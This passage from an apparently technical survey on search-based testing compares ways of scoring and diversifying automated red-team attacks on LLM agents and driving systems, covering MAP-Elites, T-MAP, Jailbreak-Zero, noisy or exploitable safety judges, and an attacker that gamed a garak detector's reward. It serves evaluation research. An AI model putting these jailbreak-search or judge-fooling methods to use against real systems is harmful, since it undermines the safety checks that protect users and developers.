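2. An evolutionary search looks for scenarios with a high predicted chance of failure and a large distance from those already in the collection.
3. When the search stops improving, the program adds one scenario from the Pareto front to the collection.
4. The search starts again with the larger collection, so near-copies of the new scenario now have low novelty.
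5. At the end, the program runs the collected scenarios in the simulator to see which ones make the agent fail.

Bartlett and colleagues compared it with the original INDAGO, which searches only for a high predicted chance of failure. They ran each program 50 times on each of three agents and grouped failures into kinds by how the agent moved. The table gives medians.

| Agent | Kinds of failure, INDAGO | Kinds of failure, INDAGO-Nexus | Reduction in time to first failure |
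|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 5 | 7 | 18% |
| Driving along a track | 3 | 5.5 | 67% |
| Walking humanoid robot | 1 | 1 | 36% |

In the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found more kinds of failure than the original program but fewer failures in total (10 against 14.5), so a tester who counted only failures would have preferred the original.

Novelty has the same drawback as realism in a Pareto search, because an attack can stay on the front just for being novel, so it matters which scenario is collected from the front. Bartlett and colleagues tried collecting either the scenario with the highest predicted chance of failure or the *knee point*, the scenario with the best trade-off between the two objectives.

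In the parking task, collecting knee points led to seven kinds of failure. Collecting the scenarios most likely to fail led to only three or four, fewer than the original INDAGO found without a novelty objective. Making novelty an objective was not enough in this task, because the program also had to use it when choosing which scenarios to keep. In the driving task, knee points led to 5 or 5.5 kinds of failure and the scenarios most likely to fail led to 6, but individual runs varied by far more than this difference. These results don't support Bartlett and colleagues' claim that knee points were consistently better for diversity. INDAGO-Nexus also uses a different evolutionary algorithm from INDAGO, so novelty may not account for the whole improvement.

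### One best attack per cell

*Quality-diversity search* keeps the best attack found for each of many kinds. The standard method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015:

1. The tester chooses one or more properties that distinguish kinds of attack, such as the task requested and the tone. Every combination of their values is a cell in a grid.
2. The program runs some starting attacks and puts each one in its cell.
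3. It picks an attack from an occupied cell, changes it and runs the new version.
4. It works out which cell the new attack belongs to.
5. If that cell is empty, the new attack goes in. If the cell is occupied, the attack with the better score stays and the program discards the other.
6. The program returns to step 3 until it has used up its runs.

According to *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models.

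Suppose the tester sorts requests to the coding agent by task and scores them by the lower of *R* and *H*:

| Cell | Attacks found | Attack kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a folder | B1, B2, D | B1 |
| Rename some files | A, E | A |
| Run an unusual script | C | C |

B1 and B2 fall in the same cell, so the program keeps only the one it found first. The score contains no term for diversity because the cells already provide it. The score also only has to rank attacks of the same kind, so the program never has to rank A, B1 and C against each other, which is what made the weights so difficult to choose. Even a weighted sum would keep the same attacks here, because B1 beats D at any weight and A beats E unless *w* is above 8/9.

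This doesn't entirely remove the conflict between *R* and *H*. If one cell contained both an ordinary request that had no effect and a bizarre one that nearly worked, the program would still have to weigh realism against harm.

*T-MAP* uses a 64-cell grid of eight kinds of harm by eight styles of attack. It first chooses a target cell, then rewrites an attack from a successful cell to fit the target. Within a cell, it ranks attacks by four levels of success, and a judge breaks ties by deciding which run came closer to the harm. This lexicographic order doesn't include realism.

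The experiments compared *T-MAP* with simpler ways of filling the same grid. Each method made 300 attempts in each of five tool environments, with GPT-5-mini as the agent. Wording overlap runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean more varied prompts.

| Method | Cells with full completion | Distinct successful sequences of tool calls | Wording overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new prompt each time | 10.0% | 6.0 | 0.32 |
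| Improve each cell's own prompt | 15.6% | 9.2 | 0.30 |
| Rewrite prompts from successful cells | 32.5% | 12.8 | 0.45 |
| *T-MAP* | 57.8% | 21.8 | 0.25 |

Rewriting prompts from successful cells succeeded twice as often as improving each cell's own prompt, so progress on one kind of attack seems to help with others. But it also produced the most repetitive wording, even though the prompts were spread over 64 cells. *T-MAP* warns that an attacker could fill most of the grid by applying different styles to the same sequence of tool calls. A full grid therefore guarantees variety only in the properties that define its cells.

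*T-MAP* avoided this repetition by analysing why earlier runs succeeded or failed and recording which tool calls worked in sequence. The comparison supports those additions but can't show whether a grid is better than a novelty bonus, because every method used the grid.

Grids also become large quickly. With 300 attempts, each of the 64 cells gets fewer than five on average. A third property with eight values would raise the number of cells to 512, so at least 212 of them would get no attempt.

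### Should diversity rank below success or beside it?

Song and colleagues use a threshold to prioritise success over diversity, reasoning that a new kind of attack is useless if it doesn't work. Their results support this, since removing the threshold lowered first-attempt success by 25 percentage points. INDAGO-Nexus treats diversity as a goal alongside success, and in the parking task it traded a higher total number of failures for more kinds of failure.

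A threshold is also less helpful early in a search. If only 2% of attempts succeed, as with the unsearched prompts in the *T-MAP* experiments, hardly any attacks receive a diversity bonus, so the bonus does little to direct the search towards new ones. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes *novelty search*, which can replace the main objective with distance from earlier behaviour. This helps if unusual failed attempts lead to successful ones, but it can also waste runs on attacks that are unusual without being useful.

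MAP-Elites combines the two positions. It puts variety first between cells, since any attack, even one that the agent refuses, can fill an empty cell. Within a cell, it compares attacks only by score.

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, provide the clearest measurements of what diversity costs. They tested attacks on Llama 3.1 8B under 14 safety policies, each covering a category of harm such as violent crime. They measured three qualities of each set of attacks:

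- *Coverage* is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the prompts succeed.
- *Diversity* is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy.
- *Fidelity* measures how closely the wording resembles that of real users, according to a small language model trained on their prompts.

They trained the attacker to prefer prompts that had drawn a harmful response in all five attempts. To increase diversity, they started with a larger pool of successful prompts and repeatedly deleted one of the two most similar. To increase fidelity, they added pairs of successful prompts and trained the attacker to prefer the one in each pair that sounded more like a real user.

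| Attacker | Coverage | Average success | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 93% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 86% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 86% | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 86% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Removing near-copies almost doubled the number of topics, but it lowered success by 3.7 percentage points and lost one of the 14 policies. These losses are small, and the method needs no novelty score for individual attacks. It ranks diversity below success, because only successful prompts enter the pool. The attacker trained for all three goals beat the untrained one on every measure, but the untrained attacker also faces a trade-off between diversity and success. When Hu and colleagues told it to avoid the topics of earlier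 successful prompts, topics per policy rose from 196 to 225, but average success fell from 21.1% to 16.3%.

Hu and colleagues suggest prioritising coverage for finding risks, diversity for safety training, and fidelity for estimating how often a product will fail in real use.

For diagnosis, a developer mainly needs a clear example of each kind of failure. A few near-copies help confirm that a failure is repeatable, but hundreds add very little. It therefore makes sense to make diversity a goal alongside success and accept a lower total, as in the parking task. A grid or a count of violation patterns suits this purpose, provided the cells or patterns correspond to problems developers would fix separately.

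Success matters more when attacks are used for retraining, because a system learns little from a request it already refuses. Variety still matters, since a narrow set of attacks teaches the system to resist only a narrow range of attacks. These are reasons to require success first and then remove duplicates. However, there is little evidence that varied attacks make retraining more effective. Hu and colleagues retrained a model twice on the attacks they had found, updating the attacker each time. The attacker's success rate fell only from 48.4% to 39.4%, and it still found about 300 topics per policy. Retraining on varied attacks clearly left the model with weaknesses, but the experiment didn't compare the varied set with a narrow one.

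An estimate of real-world failure needs neither the most successful attacks nor the most varied ones. It needs requests in the proportions in which users send them. Suppose that 99% of real requests to the coding agent are ordinary tidying jobs, which lead it to delete the protected file once in 1,000 times. The other 1% are unusual scripts, which lead it to do so half the time. The real failure rate is

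0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%

A tester who gave the two kinds equal weight for the sake of variety would get about 25%. For the same reason, the 57.8% in the *T-MAP* experiments, which is a share of cells, does not measure how often users would run into these failures.

High fidelity alone doesn't make a set of attacks diverse. Hu and colleagues score how natural the wording is, so a thousand copies of one typical request could score very well but represent only a few users.

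## Errors in the scores and tests of the search itself

The calculations so far treated *R* and *H* as exact. In practice, a judge may give the same request 0.88 on one reading and 0.93 on the next, and an agent may delete the file in one run but keep it in another. Random errors like these average out if the tester measures often enough. Repeated measurement doesn't remove systematic errors, such as a judge consistently overrating polite requests, which makes the search favour those requests.

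### Noise in close comparisons

Strict priority is the scheme most exposed to noise, because a tiny difference on the first objective overrides everything else. With realism first, E beats A by only 0.01. Suppose the judge's realism scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance that one judgement of each attack puts them in the wrong order follows in three steps:

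1. The variances of the two errors add up, so the measured difference has a variance of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 and a standard deviation of about 0.071.
2. The true difference is 0.01, which is only 0.14 of that standard deviation.
3. A normal error is large enough to reverse a difference of 0.14 standard deviations about 44% of the time.

Averaging *n* judgements of each attack divides the standard deviation by √*n*. For a 95% chance of the right order, the true difference has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

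0.01 = 1.645 × 0.0707 / √*n*, so *n* = (1.645 × 7.07)² ≈ 135

The tester would need about 270 judgements in all to settle a difference that hardly matters.

The other schemes rank A above E and make fewer mistakes. The table assumes that *H* is as noisy as *R* and ignores the limits at 0 and 1.

| Rule | Better attack | True gap in score | Standard deviation of the measured gap | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
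| Realism first | E | 0.010 | 0.071 | 44% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | A | 0.035 | 0.050 | 24% |
| Product | A | 0.072 | 0.064 | 13% |
| Minimum | A | 0.080 | 0.071 | 13% |

Noise also disables the tiebreaker, *H*. Suppose two requests both have a true *R* of 0.90, where one makes the agent delete the file and the other has no effect. *H* should decide between them, but two noisy *R* scores almost never tie exactly, so the program picks the useless request about half the time. An equally weighted sum would almost never lead to this mistake, because the summed scores of the two requests differ by 0.5.

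A tolerance removes some of these false differences. With a threshold, they matter only for attacks that score close to it. If realism counts only up to 0.4, A and E are ten standard deviations above the threshold, but B is only one above it. The judge therefore scores B below 0.4 in about 16% of cases, and B falls from first place to behind A and E.

### False members of the Pareto front

B dominates D by only 0.05 on each objective. With the same noise, if each score is judged once, each comparison is right 76% of the time, and both are right 0.76² = 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, B no longer appears to dominate D, so D joins the front. This error rate falls to 15% with four judgements of each score and to 2.5% with ten.

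Extra objectives make this error more likely, because a dominated attack can join the front by scoring higher by chance on just one objective. If B were 0.05 better than D on four equally noisy objectives, D would join the front about two thirds of the time.

NSGA-II tends to keep attacks that scored well by luck. It always ranks the attacks at the ends of a front above the rest of that front, and an unusually lucky score puts an attack at an end. The standard program also doesn't rescore survivors, so one lucky judgement can keep an attack in the search until the end. Rescoring the survivors in each round prevents this but allows fewer new attempts.

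### Why the best attack is probably overrated

Suppose the search has produced 100 equally good attacks, each with a true score of 0.45, and the judge's errors again have a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 100 normally distributed errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so luck alone will raise the top attack's score to about 0.58.

Real attacks differ in their true scores, so part of the lead is genuine. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest measured score will be about 0.63, but that attack's true score will on average be 0.54, so a second measurement will on average show only half the lead.

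The tester should therefore rerun the leading attacks and judge them by the fresh scores alone, because averaging in the old scores would bring back some of the luck. Choosing the best of ten attacks by their fresh scores creates the same bias on a smaller scale, so the winner's reported score should come from another set of runs. Each rerun has to be a new run of the agent, because having the judge reread an old transcript reduces the judge's noise but can't show whether the agent would delete the file again.

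### Inputs that please the judge

Rerunning does not help if the search has found a weakness in the judge rather than in the system under test. Even a very good judge is vulnerable to a long search. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless replies, the chance that it flags at least one is 63% over 1,000 harmless replies and almost 100% over 10,000.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four published safety judges against 6,642 human labels on replies that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. Across pairs of one harmful and one harmless reply from one of the models, the judge JailJudge scored the harmful reply higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

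People labelled only the replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so these figures leave out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The sample is still relevant to a search, because a search keeps the replies that a judge has marked as harmful. The four judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The errors changed the ranking of the attacks. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate, but it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that really were harmful. Human readers also did not find the replies consistently more harmful as the attacks progressed.

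Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When only one of the other three judges was right about a reply, the fourth was right 34–45% of the time. Collecting several flagged replies for each harmful request did help. If 20% of flagged replies are truly harmful and the errors are independent, one flagged reply gives a 20% chance of a real success, and five give a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one. The gain is smaller if the judge repeats the same mistake on similar replies.

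An attacker can also target the judge directly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that text optimised to raise a judge's scores can inflate them substantially, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on both the model and the wording of its instructions.

Sometimes the error is in the test requests rather than the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from an earlier study. That study had reported success rates above 80% in this category. Only one of the ten requests clearly called for a reply that would break the provider's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

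### Choosing a judge for training

The choice of judge matters most when an attacker model trains on the judge's verdicts. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* compared using a fixed judge, the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, with having the system under test judge its own replies against a written checklist. Using the system under test generally worked better, perhaps only because two of the three systems were larger than Qwen3-8B and so may have been better judges. The third system was Qwen3-8B, so for it the two options were the same.

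The researchers avoided testing the attacker with the judge used to train it. For goals seen in training, a much larger model applied the same kind of checklist, and success rose from 34% before training to 85% after it. For new goals, success rose only from 21% to 29%, as measured by detectors from garak, an open-source tool that looks for specific faults, often by matching patterns in text. The new goals and the change of measure may both have contributed to the smaller gain, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

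In earlier trials, the researchers used a single garak detector as the reward, and the attacks were simpler and exploited the detector more often. For example, the malware detector looked for program code, so an attacker could earn the reward by asking for an unspecified script. The researchers found no significant examples of this when they used checklists and many goals. The detectors are also imperfect as tests, because they missed code in some programming languages. All the results come from single training runs.

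### Failures that belong to one simulator

A driving simulator can mislead a search, just as a judge can. Sorokin and colleagues describe a 70-metre road with three curves on which the same lane-keeping system left its lane in two simulators but stayed in it in a third. A search that uses one simulator may collect roads where the failures come from the simulator's physics or graphics rather than from the driving system.

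Their program, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators during the search. It has separate objectives for the result in each simulator, for a small difference between the two results, and for roads unlike those already found. A road counts as a failure only if the car leaves its lane in both simulators. The researchers then reran a sample of the failures five times each in a third simulator not used in the search, and called a failure valid only if it occurred every time. This test is strict, since a road on which the car fails nine times in ten would pass it only 59% of the time.

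On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results, and 47% for searches in one simulator. The last comparison favours MultiSim because failures from a single simulator had to recur in both other simulators, while MultiSim had already filtered its failures through two.

The number of valid failures is a fairer measure, and its results are more mixed. For one of the three driving systems, the best single simulator found about as many valid failures as the best pair. For another, two of the three pairs found more than the single simulators. Validity also varied widely with the choice of pair. The pair that reached 99% and 98% on two systems reached only about 25% on the third, where a different pair reached 80%.

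Running everything twice takes a lot of computing time, so the researchers also trained a classifier to predict which roads would produce disagreements and skipped those roads. On the third system, this raised the average number of valid failures from 4.1 to 8.3. On the first, it raised the average from 23.0 to 25.3 but lowered the share of failures that were valid from 98.5% to 92.9%.

This study counts a failure as valid if it recurs in another simulator, and nobody drove the roads in a real car. Simulators that share a fault will produce the same false failure, just as the safety judges agreed on wrong verdicts.

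### How to compare two scoring schemes

When two searches use different scoring rules, their results can differ for some other reason, most commonly the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack could choose the best of 392 replies to each request, while the rival got one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

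The budget should be measured in whatever is scarce, such as simulator time or calls to the agent. Sorokin and colleagues gave each method the same number of hours, so the time MultiSim spent on its second simulator reduced the number of roads it could try.

Each comparison also needs a baseline that doesn't use the score to guide the search. For language models, the baseline can simply resend the original request many times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks reached 88%, and many were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' success may have come from repetition.

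Experiments that compare scores should keep the search algorithm the same and change only the score. Several of the comparisons in earlier sections changed both, including those for MoEvA2 and INDAGO-Nexus. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes such experiments easier by providing a common framework for 37 attacks in which testers can replace the attack, the judge or the system under test separately, although its own results compare whole attacks. Those results also show that testing with only one attack or system can mislead, since one attack succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5% of the time and another 90.5%.

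*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison. It applies four kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to a model's inputs, each at one of six levels. The search looks for combinations that reduce the model's performance while keeping the inputs close to the originals, a conflict much like the one between *H* and *R*. There are only 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, so *TESTNAV* could run them all to find the true Pareto front. It then compared NSGA-II, random search and single-score genetic searches on the same budget. NSGA-II recovered the whole front up to 2.15 times as fast as the other guided searches.

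The guided search still had to try between 36% and 89% of all the combinations, depending on the task. A random search that never repeats a combination must try *k*/(*k* + 1) of them on average to find all *k* members of a front. For a front of 20 that is 95%, so guidance saved little on tasks at the upper end of the range.

The single-score searches used the same genetic settings as NSGA-II, which isolates the effect of the ranking. But Arif and colleagues chose those settings by trying 64 combinations on the same four benchmarks and keeping the one that worked best for NSGA-II. Recovering a Pareto front is also what Pareto search is designed to do, so the result doesn't show which method finds the most useful single attack.

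Tuning can easily decide a comparison between scoring schemes. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) varied one weight in a fitness function. In 34 of 39 test problems, this changed the share of runs that found a failure, by 2 to 62 percentage points (24 on average). A tester who tries many weights for one scheme and only the default for the other will probably find the first one better. Both schemes need the same amount of tuning, on problems that the final comparison doesn't use.

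Repeated runs are just as necessary. Suppose one scheme finds a failure in 60% of its runs and another in 40%. If the tester runs each once, the worse scheme appears better 16% of the time and the two tie 48% of the time. With ten runs each, the standard error of the measured difference is 22 percentage points, slightly larger than the true difference of 20. With 100 runs each, it falls to 7.

Finally, the oracle that decides the comparison must be separate from the fitness function. Otherwise the scheme that exploits the judge best will win. Using the same independent judge for both schemes isn't always enough, because its errors may favour one of them. If α is the true success rate, then

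expected reported rate = (share of real successes flagged) × α + (share of failures flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge classifies 80% of the replies from each system correctly. For one system, the judge flags 90% of real successes and 30% of failures, so the reported rate is 60%. For the other, it flags 76% and 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The judge's error rates can also differ between two scoring schemes if the schemes lead to different styles of attack, so the tester has to check a sample of each scheme's results by hand.

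### Hypervolume and what it hides

Comparing two Pareto searches requires a way to score a whole front. The usual measure is *hypervolume*, the size of the region that the attacks on the front dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives and the origin as the reference point, each attack covers a rectangle that is *R* wide and *H* high, and overlapping parts count once. For A, B and C:

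| Range of *R* | Highest *H* over that range | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.90 (C) | 0.0900 |
| 0.10 to 0.45 | 0.45 (B) | 0.1575 |
| 0.45 to 0.90 | 0.10 (A) | 0.0450 |
| **Total** | | **0.2925** |

Hypervolume handles some of the awkward cases well. D adds nothing because B dominates it, and E adds only 0.0002, although NSGA-II would keep E before A. Removing B lowers the hypervolume by 0.1225, compared with 0.045 for removing either A or C.

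But the result depends on the reference point. Measured from 0.10 on both objectives, A and C contribute nothing, and the total is B's 0.1225. The direction of the objectives matters too. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) also measures from the origin, but uses hypervolume to rate image classifiers. The attacker in that paper wants a small change to the image and low confidence in the correct answer, so a larger area means a more robust classifier.

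A more serious problem is that hypervolume ignores priorities. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, give the example of choosing features for a software product, where a valid combination matters more than a cheap one. Hypervolume treats both objectives alike, so it can reward a search for products that don't work. The same thing can happen with the coding agent, if the tester accepts any request with an *R* of at least 0.4:

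| What the search found | Hypervolume | Distinct failures | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.29 | 0 | File survives |
| One request with *R* = 0.70 and *H* = 0.70 | 0.49 | 0 | File survives |
| One request with *R* = 0.40 and *H* = 1 | 0.40 | 1 | File deleted |
| Three different requests, each with *R* = 0.40 and *H* = 1 | 0.40 | 3 | File deleted |

The second search has the highest hypervolume, although the agent never deleted the file. The measure also can't distinguish between the last two searches, because identical scores cover the same area.

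Counting distinct failures tells them apart and excludes near misses. But the count depends on how the tester groups failures, and rewording the rules can change the groups, as it did in the driving tests. A deleted scratch file and a deleted database also count the same. The worst failure found shows how bad things can get, but it doesn't measure variety and may not distinguish two methods, as when Chang and colleagues compared their samplers.

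Hypervolume is more useful for deciding when to stop a search. Sorokin and colleagues tracked it over time and found that searches with one simulator levelled off early, while MultiSim was still improving slightly at the end. More time would probably have helped only MultiSim. The hypervolume values can't be compared between MultiSim and the single-simulator searches, because MultiSim had four objectives and the others had two.
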